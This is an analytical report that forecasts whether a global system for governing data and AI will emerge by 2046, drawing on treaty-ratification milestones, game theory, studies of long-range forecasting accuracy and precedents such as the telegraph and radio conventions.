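# Forecasting whether a global system for governing data and AI will emerge by the mid-2040s

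## What is being forecast, and what would count as a global system

Data governance consists of the rules on who may collect, store, use, share and move data, and the authorities that enforce them. Artificial intelligence (AI) governance consists of the rules and bodies that steer how companies and governments build and use AI systems. National governments, and in Europe the European Union (EU), write most of the law in both fields, and no international body has authority over them. Proposals for such a body have multiplied since about 2023, as have international meetings and declarations. This report forecasts whether these efforts will grow into a shared international system between December 2026 and December 2046.

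The forecast needs a definition of the outcome that an optimist and a pessimist would apply in the same way. Such a definition is hard to find, partly because data governance covers so much. *Data*, a 2021 commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, lists privacy law, content regulation, antitrust, digital trade, intellectual property and cybersecurity as parts of it. The movement of personal data across borders is the part that most directly brings one state's law into conflict with another's.

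### One customer list under three sets of law

A retailer with two million customers each in the EU, the US and China might want to keep all six million records in one database that its staff in Chicago and Shanghai can access.

The European records fall under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, in force since May 2018. The GDPR covers Europeans' data wherever the company handling it is based, so it applies to the retailer even though its head office is in Chicago. To send the records there, the retailer needs a legal mechanism that satisfies EU law. In the Schrems cases, the EU's Court of Justice struck down mechanisms that American companies were using. *The Transnational Data Governance Problem*, by Arner, Castellano and Selga, treats the episode as a clear example of legal systems colliding.

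The requirements for the Chinese records depend mainly on how many people the data covers. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, set the present thresholds in March 2024, which the law firm Freshfields has summarised. A company that sends abroad the ordinary personal data of fewer than 100,000 people in a year needs no approval. Between 100,000 and one million people, it must file a standard contract with the regulator or obtain a certificate. Above one million, it must pass a security assessment. For sensitive data, the assessment begins at 10,000 people. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) describes the same three routes and adds that operators of critical infrastructure cannot use the exemption. Our retailer needs the assessment because it has two million Chinese customers.

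A US Department of Justice rule now prohibits some transactions and restricts others that could give "countries of concern" access to sensitive personal data in bulk, with numerical thresholds for what counts as bulk. McDermott's *US Data Security Program limits sensitive data transfers* lists these countries as China (with Hong Kong and Macao), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The rule covers access as well as transfer, and it applies to foreign individuals living in those countries. An employee in Shanghai who opens sensitive American records on a server in Chicago may therefore fall under it, even though no file has moved.

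Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) repeats the common description of digital policy as "rights-driven" in the EU, "market-driven" in the US and "state-driven" in China. A retailer operating in all three may well end up with three databases. But the labels go out of date quickly. China loosened its data export rules in 2024, while the US, which championed open data flows for decades, has introduced a restriction of its own on security grounds. Forecasters should be wary of assuming that any of the three positions will last until 2046.

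### Why negotiators now take data and AI together

Training AI models on data limits what data rules can achieve. A company can delete a customer's record from a database, but removing it from a model trained on that record can be difficult or impossible, as the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data points out in a brief for a UN working group on data governance. The brief distinguishes training data from inference data, meaning the prompts and other inputs that people send to a finished model. Ordinary retention and deletion rules can still apply to inference data, but they are much less effective for information that a developer has already built into a model and carried over into its successors.

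Data law and AI law also affect each other across borders. If one country protects personal data strictly and its neighbour does not, developers have a reason to train their models in the neighbouring country. A government that wants its data law to be effective therefore has an interest in other governments' AI law, and the two subjects are discussed at the same meetings. One example is the UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024, which formally put data governance on the UN's agenda for the first time, according to Digital Watch's *Decoding the UN CSTD Working Group on Data Governance online series*. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, also lists privacy and personal data protection among the principles of its AI treaty.

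Data and AI are still separate subjects. A ban on weapons that choose targets on their own would not cover customer records, and a rule on exporting hospital files would matter even in a world without AI. States could conclude a treaty on one subject and fail on the other. An agreement on either counts for scoring, and the forecaster notes which it was.

### Signed, ratified, in force

In political science, a regime is a set of rules and procedures that states accept on one subject, usually with a body to run them. A regime complex is a cluster of overlapping regimes with no single authority above them. The Carnegie Endowment gives the example of climate change, which has several treaties, a scientific panel, funds and clubs of large economies, and it expects AI governance to develop similarly. In spring 2023, the founders of OpenAI proposed an agency for superintelligence modeled on the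 International Atomic Energy Agency, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea. Less than a year later, by the Endowment's account, the search for a single institution had faded.

Regimes are based on agreements that differ in legal force. A treaty binds its parties under international law. A government that ignores a non-binding agreement, such as a declaration of principles, damages only its reputation. The Endowment expects non-binding texts to come first because states need years to negotiate and ratify a treaty, and it thinks treaties on many AI issues will not be achievable in the short and medium term.

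A treaty also passes through stages that are often confused in headlines. A government signs to show that it intends to join. It then gives its formal consent by ratifying, usually after its parliament approves. The treaty enters into force once it has the number of ratifications its text requires, and it then binds the governments that ratified it.

The Council of Europe's AI treaty shows how long the gap between these steps can be. It opened for signature in September 2024 as the first binding international treaty on AI. The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records 21 signatures, from the EU and 20 states, including the US, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. It records one ratification, by the EU, on 15 May 2026. Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* that the treaty needs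 five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count toward those three. At least four more ratifications are needed before the treaty binds anyone.

### Why the plain question has no answer

The forecast that "a global system will emerge" is still too vague to be proved wrong, starting with the word "global". Three initiatives have some claim to that word. The Council of Europe has a second treaty in the making, an updated version of its data protection convention. The Council's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026), on Moldova's ratification in May 2026, describes the treaty as ["the only global, legally binding treaty protecting privacy and personal data"], though 34 states are about a sixth of the world's total. The World AI Cooperation Organization,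 which China proposed, has 29 founding signatories. The UN's new dialogue on AI drew nearly 170 states to its first session but makes no rules.

The term "system" is no more precise. Arner and colleagues offered three routes out of the conflict over data: bilateral deals, coalitions of willing states that share data through agreed channels, and a worldwide framework nicknamed a "Digital Bretton Woods". They favoured a mixture. If there were a dozen bilateral deals and two coalitions in 2046, observers could disagree about whether these formed a system. "Emerge" is also ambiguous, since it might mean that states sign an agreement, that it enters into force or that states comply with it.

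The phrase "a global system for governing data and AI" is so loose that neither an enthusiast nor a sceptic would have to admit an error. An enthusiast could declare success today, and a sceptic who expected something like a nuclear inspectorate could still declare failure after twenty years of treaty-making.

### Five levels of outcome

The table splits the claim into five outcomes, each specific enough for an independent reader to check. An outcome counts if it occurs at any time up to December 2046, even if the arrangement later collapses.

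| Level | Who must take part | What must exist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nearly all states | A standing forum on data or AI governance |
| 2 | The US, China and the EU | Non-binding principles that all three have accepted |
| 3 | At least 20 states, from more than one continent | A treaty in force with duties on how its parties govern data or AI |
| 4 | As level 3, with the US, China and the EU or its members among the parties | The same, in force for all three |
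| 5 | As level 4 | The same, with a working body that has legal power to inspect or penalise the parties |

Level 1 has arguably been reached. The UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus, and EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) calls it the first universal forum on the subject under an Assembly mandate. The next session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). It is uncertain whether the forum counts as "standing", because it has held only one session and may not last.

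Level 2 has arguably been reached too. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that the US had led and more than 120 states had co-sponsored (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). China had also taken part in the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. On data, the Global Digital Compact contains a promise to support "interoperability between national, regional and international data policy frameworks", quoted in ITU's *Interoperable data governance*. A strict judge could object that letting a resolution pass shows only weak acceptance, and in at least one case the objection has force. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but the US was not a member at the time and, after rejoining, had still not adopted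 the text by early 2024.

The open question therefore concerns levels 3 to 5, though on a loose reading states met level 3 long ago. In 1981 the Council of Europe opened a data protection treaty, Convention 108, which is binding, in force and no longer limited to Europe. It now has 55 member states, according to the Council of Europe's *Convention 108 and 108+*. People who ask about the next twenty years have something newer in mind, so level 3 covers only treaties that enter into force after December 2026 and excludes revised versions of older ones. The revision of Convention 108 needs 38 ratifications and had 34 in May 2026. If it counted, a forecaster could call level 3 close to certain for data and would have learned very little. However, if the US and China both joined the old convention or its revision, that would be a significant change, and the treaty would then count at both levels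 3 and 4.

The EU also complicates the count because it ratified the AI treaty for the whole territory of its 27 members. If that ratification counted as 27 states, the treaty would pass the level 3 test on the day it entered into force, with as few as four other parties. The stricter rule counts the EU's ratification once, and each state that ratifies in its own name once. Under that rule, the treaty needs 19 states besides the EU, which is all but one of the present signatories unless others join. That target is demanding but not unreasonable over twenty years.

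Levels 3, 4 and 5 are nested. Every treaty that satisfies level 5 satisfies level 4, and every treaty that satisfies level 4 satisfies level 3, so the probabilities can only fall (or at best stay equal) as the level rises. In symbols, the probability of level 4 is

P(4) = P(3) × P(4 | 3),

where the last term is the chance of level 4 given that states have reached level 3. The same step leads from level 4 to level 5. With invented figures, a 50% chance of level 3, a 20% chance that the three powers then join and a 30% chance that inspection or penalties follow would give 50%, 10% and 3%. A forecaster who rates level 4 as likelier than level 3 has made a mistake, whatever happens in the world. People make this mistake quite easily, because a detailed story about Washington and Beijing founding an inspectorate is more vivid than the bare statement that some treaty will exist.

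Levels 1 and 2 are not part of this nesting, because twenty middle-sized states could bring a treaty into force without any agreement between the US and China.

### Cases that would strain the count

A treaty between the US and China alone would be the hardest case to classify, and recent events make it worth considering. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a television interview that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is one side's account of an understanding between two leaders, and a successor could drop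 it. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that the talks should remain a modest exchange of technical practice and not aim at an arms-control deal.

Even a full treaty between the two leading AI powers would miss level 3, because it would have only two parties. Such a treaty could still do more than a convention among twenty states that build no advanced models. But the question is about a global system, so it is better to forecast the bilateral treaty separately and report it beside the score. The White House said that the two countries' leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so scoring has to go by what an agreement regulates, whatever its drafters call the technology.

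Some treaties establish organisations, such as the one 29 countries signed in Shanghai in July 2026 to create the World AI Cooperation Organization. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among the founders, with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, but not the US or any EU member. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives the aims as international cooperation and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". If 20 of the signatories ratify, a binding agreement among 20 states will exist, but membership alone does not oblige a state to govern AI in a particular way. The organisation would count towards level 3 only if its charter, or a later treaty under it, imposed such duties on members.

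If it did, and the Council of Europe's treaty also grew past 20 parties, the world would have two binding regimes, one including China and the other perhaps including the US and the EU. Both would meet level 3, but level 4 would remain unmet. This outcome is plausible. The Carnegie Endowment warns that a regime complex gives dissatisfied countries room to build rival bodies, and that strategic adversaries such as the US and China are especially prone to do so.

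A treaty that nobody obeys still counts at levels 3 and 4, because outsiders can rarely see what a state does with its intelligence files or its military models. A forecast of level 3 or 4 is therefore a forecast of law, and it gives only an upper limit on the probability that states will both adopt such a treaty and obey it. Even full obedience might change less than a treaty's title suggests. The Council of Europe's AI treaty excludes national defence and most research and development, and its parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Its oversight body would not satisfy level 5, because it is a conference of the parties' own representatives that assesses how far members have carried out the treaty and makes recommendations.

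Finally, states can adopt common rules without an agreement by copying one another's laws, as many have copied the GDPR. To a company this may feel like a global system. It does not count as one here, because no state is obliged to any other to keep the rules, and each can repeal its own version. Like the bilateral treaty, it should be forecast separately.

### What kind of problem, and which precedents

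How likely states are to reach any of these levels depends on what they gain by cheating. In a coordination problem, each state does best by following the same rule as the others. Suppose two states choose between rule A and rule B, and each earns 3 points if their choices match and 0 if they differ. Once both have settled on A, a state that switches alone drops from 3 points to 0, so nobody needs to inspect for compliance. The states may still disagree beforehand about which rule to adopt, because each would like the common rule to be its own.

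In a restraint problem, each state gains by breaking the rule while the other keeps it. Suppose two states must each choose whether to hold back or press ahead with a technology. If both hold back, each gets 3 points; if both press ahead, each gets 1; if only one presses ahead, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, each state gets one more point by pressing ahead (4 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so both press ahead and get 1 point each, although each would have preferred 3.

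An agreement to hold back can survive if it changes those numbers. Suppose a state caught cheating loses 2 points. Cheating then gains 1 point but carries an expected loss of 2 times the chance of detection, so the agreement holds only if that chance is above one half. Parties detect cheating through verification, which means checking that others keep the agreement. A body with level 5 powers can impose the penalty, though the fear of losing future cooperation sometimes deters cheating too.

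Data governance involves both coordination and restraint problems. A common standard contract for sending customer records abroad is mostly a coordination problem, since every state's companies save money when the forms match. The temptation to relax privacy law to attract AI developers is a restraint problem. So is data localisation, a legal duty to keep certain data inside a country, at least where a government uses it to shelter local firms while its own exporters enjoy open markets elsewhere. Military AI is almost entirely a restraint problem. Inspectors would therefore matter little to a treaty on contract forms, but a treaty on weapons could hardly work without them.

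The distinction also guides the choice of precedents. To estimate whether a new restaurant will last five years, a forecaster can start with the share of earlier restaurants that did. The earlier restaurants are the reference class, meaning the past cases used for comparison, and the share that lasted is the base rate. For treaties, the estimate depends heavily on which reference class is used. Agreements on technical standards may have a very different base rate from agreements to give up weapons, and a forecaster who picks the class after deciding on the answer can get almost any figure.

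The classes are also small. If 3 of 10 comparable efforts succeeded, the usual 95% range for the underlying rate runs from about 11% to about 60%. The precedents also differ in how long they took, some five years and others fifty. Forecasters deal with this by using the hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. A steady hazard of 2% a year gives a chance of about one in three over twenty years.

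## How accurate twenty-year forecasts of world politics have been

Few people have put probabilities on world politics twenty years ahead, and fewer have checked them afterward. The most useful record comes from a side project that Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, began in 1988. His forecasters did well on the spread of nuclear weapons and less well on changes to borders, so how well people can forecast a new treaty depends largely on which of the two it resembles.

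### Scoring a probability

If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it does not happen, the forecast may still have been reasonable. Only a run of forecasts can show whether the probabilities were any good. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

- A 90% forecast of an event that happens scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01.
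- A 90% forecast of an event that does not happen scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81.

Lower scores are better. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, which is very easy to beat when the events are rare. If one event in ten happens, always answering 0% gives an average score of 0.10, and always answering 10% gives 0.09. A good forecaster of such events has to score below 0.09.

The score depends on two skills, calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. They discriminate well if they give high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. In a town where it rains one day in ten, someone who forecasts a 10% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help people decide which days to carry an umbrella. Knowing the base rate can be enough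 for calibration, but discrimination requires knowledge of the particular case.

### Nuclear weapons and borders, 1988 to 2022

In 1988 Tetlock asked 13 forecasters how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them states, was to declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 forecasters the same question about 21 candidates, most of them the same. He also asked this second group 40 questions about whether borders would change, through either secession or a shift in the boundary between two states. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them all in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

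The team wanted questions that were neither trivial nor hopeless, so it left out countries such as Iceland, which nobody expected to build a bomb, and chose subjects in which 5% to 25% of cases change over 25 years. For nuclear weapons, the base rate was 5 of 42, or 12%. India accounts for one of the five, and Pakistan and North Korea for two each, because they were candidates in both rounds. For borders, the base rate was 9 of 40, or 23%. The nine include the secession from Sudan and the border changes between Russia and Ukraine.

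Specialists identified themselves. In 1988, four people agreed that a good part of their career had dealt with nuclear weapons or their spread. In 1997, the criterion was stricter: specialists had to have written on the subject. Eleven people qualified on proliferation and nine on borders. The rest were highly educated generalists, so the results do not compare experts with the public.

Across all three horizons, the proliferation specialists averaged a Brier score of 0.034 and the others 0.057. On borders, the specialists averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference easily small enough to be due to chance. The results for the 25-year forecasts alone, which are closest to the horizon of 2046, are as follows.

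| 25-year Brier scores | Specialists | Others | Always the base rate | Always "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Border change | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Always giving the base rate is harder to beat than it looks, because the rate was calculated from what happened later, which nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997. Both groups still beat it in both subjects, though only narrowly on borders.

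The specialists did better on proliferation almost entirely because they were better at distinguishing the countries that would go nuclear from those that would not. In 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that did not, while the generalists gave 52% and 13%. The specialists also raised fewer false alarms. When they put a probability above 50%, they were wrong in 15 of 66 cases, against 37 of 83 for the generalists. On borders, the specialists gave 37% to the changes that happened and 14% to those that did not, and the generalists did marginally better.

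*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, the same team's reply to three commentators, adds a measure of how fast discrimination fades: how often forecasters had given a higher probability to a case that came true than to one that did not. Guessing would produce 50%. For proliferation specialists, the figure fell only from 98% at five years to 97% at twenty-five, while for borders it fell from 86% to 75%.

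Most forecasters who put a risk at 10% or more over five years raised their estimates too little for longer periods, and the proliferation specialists made this mistake least. The average of several people's forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's, and the gain was largest at 25 years.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. Few people in 1988 expected to find any skill at 25 years, so the long-range questions were an afterthought. The groups were small, participants described their own expertise, and they spent about a minute on each country. They answered in steps of ten percentage points, so someone who believed a risk was 3% had to write either 0% or 10%. Of all the answers, 65% were zero.

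Despite the number of forecasts, the evidence on proliferation is thin. The main statistical test uses 126 combinations of country, year and horizon, but a country went nuclear in only ten of them. The whole finding depends on three countries, and Pakistan alone supplies five of the ten cases. In the study's checks of alternative histories, counting Iran as a nuclear power from 2008 slightly widened the specialists' lead, while a wider arms race in the Middle East would have narrowed it. A nuclear war would have hurt the specialists' results more. In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the chance of one within 25 years at 11% on average, against 18% for the other forecasters, so they would have scored worse on that question.

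### The sceptics' case

Skeptics of twenty-year forecasts argue that the effects of small accidents compound. In their view, a close election or a failed coup sends events down a different path, and after twenty years there are so many possible paths that knowing the starting point doesn't help predict the outcome. Tetlock once came close to this view. He wrote that there was no evidence of anyone predicting geopolitics or economics ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious", a remark quoted in a review for Open Philanthropy, a research funder.

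Sceptics can accept every score in the table and still object that the questions were too easy. Any attentive newspaper reader in 1997 could have ruled out Sweden and Brazil as nuclear powers, and including many such near-zero forecasts makes everyone look more accurate. Tetlock and colleagues answer that the specialists still did better when only the hard cases were counted, whether those were the three countries that did go nuclear or a longer list that included Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya. But they concede the broader objection, since they chose subjects that forecasters had a reasonable chance of predicting, and they call the period "placid".

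The timing of the border questions makes that concession more serious. Tetlock did not ask about borders in the 1988 round, and the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up in the early 1990s, before the second round. The border scores therefore come from the quieter years after the largest wave of new states in a generation, and cannot show whether specialists would have foreseen it.

The study is best read as proof that some long-range political forecasting is possible. It cannot provide an average success rate for forecasts of world politics, because nobody knows how to define the full set of questions from which to draw a fair sample.

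### Forecasts of technology

Researchers have scored more forecasts about technology, but by looser standards. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed and gave partial credit for near misses. A technology counted as existing if it had passed its tests, gone on sale or entered experimental use anywhere in the world. Accuracy averaged 0.76 overall, with 0.87 for predictions about information, such as sensors and electronic warfare, and 0.65 for those about weapons, vehicles and armour.

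The same paper cites a lower success rate from Fye and coworkers, who found that only 14% of technology forecasts with horizons of 11 years or more succeeded, compared with 38–39% of shorter ones. The two results differ partly because Fye's team scored timing more strictly, requiring the event to happen within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year. A prediction made in 2000 for 2020 passed only if the technology arrived between 2014 and 2026, whereas under Kott and Perconti's rule it passed if the technology arrived at any time up to 2020. People are evidently much better at predicting what will happen than when. This is somewhat reassuring here, because a forecast of a treaty "by December 2046" does not have to name the year.

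These results offer limited reassurance, because Kott and Perconti did not count the technologies that appeared without anyone predicting them. They also removed caveats from the original forecasts, so that "possible, if research succeeds" became a flat prediction. Most importantly, they deliberately excluded politics. They judged whether a weapon was ready, not whether any army had chosen to buy it, because they thought technical and political developments should be forecast separately. A treaty is entirely a political development. Foreseeing in 2000 that computers would one day write software would not have particularly helped anyone predict how governments would respond.

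In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser tried to find out for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) how accurate long-range forecasts have been, but he could conclude little because old forecasts are hard to score. Many are too vague. One forecast from 1964 was for "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is specific enough to check. Most of the old forecasters gave no probabilities, so readers cannot tell how confident they were. Often there is also no baseline to compare the forecasts with. For example, a prediction that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years would be correct but would show no skill.

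The prediction that "a global system will emerge" is so vague that many different outcomes could confirm it. The five outcome levels make the prediction more specific, and the base rate provides a benchmark to beat. But judging accuracy requires many cases, and this question provides only one. A 30% forecast of level 3 will score 0.09 if no such treaty enters into force and 0.49 if one does, but neither score is enough to judge whether 30% was a sensible estimate in 2026.

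### Is a new regime more like a bomb or a border?

Daniel Treisman, one of the three commentators, proposed an explanation for the gap between the two subjects, and Tetlock and colleagues accept it. Proliferation has regular causes. A state needs the technical means and a motive strong enough to outweigh sanctions, so a specialist who asks a few questions about each candidate will predict most cases correctly. Borders change in many ways, each with its own local history, so a scholar of Quebec has no special insight into Eritrea.

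There is a good argument that the birth of a regime is like weapons proliferation. A treaty must go through drafting, signature and ratification, mostly in public and over several years. Anyone can look up how many signatures and ratifications the Council of Europe's AI treaty has, and a specialist will also know which parliaments are slow and which governments sign treaties they never ratify. States' motives are also fairly regular, and depend largely on whether the treaty deals with a problem of coordination or of restraint. A short checklist could cover much of this, as it can for a suspected weapons programme.

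One reason to compare forecasting a global regime to forecasting border changes, rather than nuclear proliferation, is that most of the treaties that could enter into force by 2046 have not been drafted. Public milestones help forecasters only once a treaty has a text. Whether anyone drafts these treaties may depend on a war, an election or a serious accident involving AI. Opinion in this field can also swing quickly, as it did in 2023 over an international agency for superintelligence. A government can decide alone to build a bomb, whereas a regime needs the consent of many governments at once, and any of the important ones can wreck it. The physics of nuclear weapons also stayed the same from 1988 to 2022, while AI and the reasons for governing it will change by 2046.

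Each argument seems right about a different level. Level 3 needs any 20 of nearly 200 states, and specialists can follow ratifications as they slowly accumulate. Level 4 needs the United States and China in the same treaty, which depends on a few leaders and on events that push the two countries together or apart. That is much closer to the politics of borders. Forecasters can therefore let current evidence move their estimate further from the base rate for level 3 than for level 4.

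At 25 years, forecasts of proliferation were on average six percentage points too high, while forecasts of border change were three points too low. So people don't always exaggerate the chance of dramatic political change. If level 4 does behave like a border, a forecaster who dismisses it as impossible also risks being wrong.

### AI forecasters in late 2026

AI systems have recently become about as good at forecasting as the best people, at least on questions that resolve soon. Agence France-Presse reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that AI systems took first and second place in September in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before. A human was still in second place on 20 August, according to the leaderboard reproduced in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026).

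*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a more controlled comparison between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots, on questions from May to August 2026. The teams finished almost level, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question. If the teams had been equally good, luck would have produced a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every bot.

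A separate benchmark has produced similar results. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests forecasters only on questions whose answers nobody knows when the forecasts are submitted. By July 2026 several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on extrapolation. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, objects in *Not So Fast* that many of the questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are unlike the novel problems with little data that decision-makers face. Forecasting a new international regime is certainly one of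 those problems.

None of this is much evidence about forecasts for 2046, because a contest that lasts a few months cannot reliably distinguish between forecasters who disagree widely about the long run. Suppose one forecaster believes that a treaty has a 2% chance of entering into force in any given year, and another believes 6%. Over a four-month contest, their forecasts would be 0.7% and 2%. If no treaty enters into force, their Brier scores would be 0.00005 and 0.0004, both close to a perfect score of zero. Over twenty years, the same annual chances compound to 33% and 71%.

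Short-range questions also depend more on knowledge of current events. Metaculus drew the 297 scored questions of its spring 2026 tournament from events that would resolve between January and May. Over a few months, most of the relevant leaders, laws and technologies are already in place, so a system that reads the news quickly and thoroughly has a large advantage. By 2046 most of today's leaders will have left office, and governments will be reacting to AI systems that nobody has built yet. Bot makers can also learn from hundreds of results every season, but no such feedback exists for twenty-year forecasts. Asking a current model to forecast from the standpoint of 1997 can't replace it, because the model's training data covers what happened next.

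Longer tests have begun. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes ForecastBench as including questions with horizons of up to 3,650 days, so the first ten-year results will arrive in the mid-2030s. But these questions are only about whether a statistical series, such as a share price or an economic indicator, will be above or below a given value.

Human and machine forecasters also have a poor record on AI progress, which will shape what governments feel they need to regulate. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that even the best of them have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. AI did solve one, so that forecast had a Brier score of 0.90.

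AI forecasters are more useful for the parts of a long forecast that resolve soon, such as whether the Council of Europe's treaty will have its fifth ratification by the end of 2027. They may be less reliable on the conditional steps, such as the chance of reaching level 4 once states have reached level 3. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The specialists Alexander spoke to thought the systems still trailed the best humans.

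## Precedents where states gained from common standards: telegraph, radio, aviation, finance and the internet

The most encouraging precedents for a global data regime are technologies that worked badly across borders until states followed the same rules. The table lists five. They are not a representative sample, because people forget the standards that didn't spread. The five are therefore better evidence of how such agreements come about than of how often they do.

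| Case | Technology spread | First wide agreement | Who joined | What held it up | What removed the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph | 1840s | 1865 | 20 states, nearly all European | Separate systems, tariffs and regional unions | A French draft built on rules already in use |
| Radio | About 1900 | 1906 | 27 nations took part | Contracts with the Marconi Company | Exemptions, then pressure after the Titanic |
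| Aviation | About 1909 | 1919 | 27 signatories | Dispute over who controls airspace | The First World War |
| Finance | 1970s | 1990, non-binding | 16 founding members, later most of the world | Havens profited from lax rules | Public listing of weak countries |
| Internet | 1990s | No general treaty; ICANN founded in 1998 | Nearly every country uses its addresses | Dispute over US control | The US gave up its role in 2016 |

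The three treaties came within about twenty years of the technology's arrival, but each took effect without at least one leading power.

### The telegraph

In 1850 a telegram from France to the Grand Duchy of Baden had to stop at Strasbourg. A French operator wrote it out and handed it to a colleague from Baden, who translated it and sent it on through Kehl, across the Rhine. This account comes from *Paris, 1865* (2015), an anniversary history by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that grew out of the telegraph treaties.

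Governments first addressed the problem through bilateral agreements. Prussia needed 15 conventions with other German states to connect Berlin with the edges of its scattered territory. In 1849 it agreed with Austria on a line from Berlin to Vienna, with a shared station at the frontier. The line could not carry messages both ways at once, so Austrian telegrams had priority on even days and Prussian ones on odd days.

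Bilateral agreements soon become unmanageable as more states join. If 20 states all want links with one another, they need 190 agreements (20 × 19 ÷ 2). A twenty-first state would then need 20 more, whereas under a common convention it would sign only one.

Two regional telegraph unions formed in Europe, one around Prussia and Austria in 1850 and one around France in 1855. The two unions' rules were already similar when the French government invited the rest of Europe to Paris. Delegates signed a general convention in May 1865, after two and a half months of talks. Only 11 of its 63 articles were new, and it took effect in January 1866.

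Seven of the 20 signatories were German states that were absorbed into other countries or the German Empire by 1871, so even then the number of parties was a poor measure of a treaty's reach. Britain had one of Europe's most important networks, but the French did not invite it because private companies ran its telegraphs. It joined in 1871, after nationalising them.

From 1857 the union around Prussia also put lasting obligations in a convention and technical details in separate regulations, which its members could update without reopening the convention. ITU still works this way. States were more cautious about creating an institution. In 1865 they rejected a French proposal for a permanent commission, but three years later they agreed to an office in Bern, which according to ITU started with a staff of three.

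### Radio and the Marconi contracts

Guglielmo Marconi's company, the early leader in radio, was an obstacle to common standards. Its policy was that stations using its equipment should not exchange messages with stations using other makes. In 1902 Prince Henry of Prussia, sailing home across the Atlantic, tried to send a courtesy message to President Theodore Roosevelt. The American shore station refused it because the ship's equipment was of a different make.

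Germany responded by inviting eight other countries to Berlin in 1903. The head of the German delegation attacked Marconi's practices and warned of a war of all against all, according to Neilson's (1904) translation of the proceedings, *Preliminary Conference at Berlin on Wireless Telegraphy (August 1903)*. Germany also had a strategic motive, since Britain already dominated the undersea cables. Britain and Italy led the opposition, but the conference still produced a draft for a future treaty.

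The full conference followed in Berlin in 1906. Its central proposal, article 3, required coastal stations and ships to exchange messages whatever equipment they used. The American delegate Tower (1906) reported in *Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State* that Britain and Italy could not accept this without breaking contracts with Marconi. The conference kept article 3 but let a government exempt certain coastal stations if it opened others nearby that served everyone. The US also wanted ships to accept messages from one another, which the British promised to fight "tooth and nail". Delegates put that rule in a separate agreement so that Britain and Italy could sign the main treaty without it.

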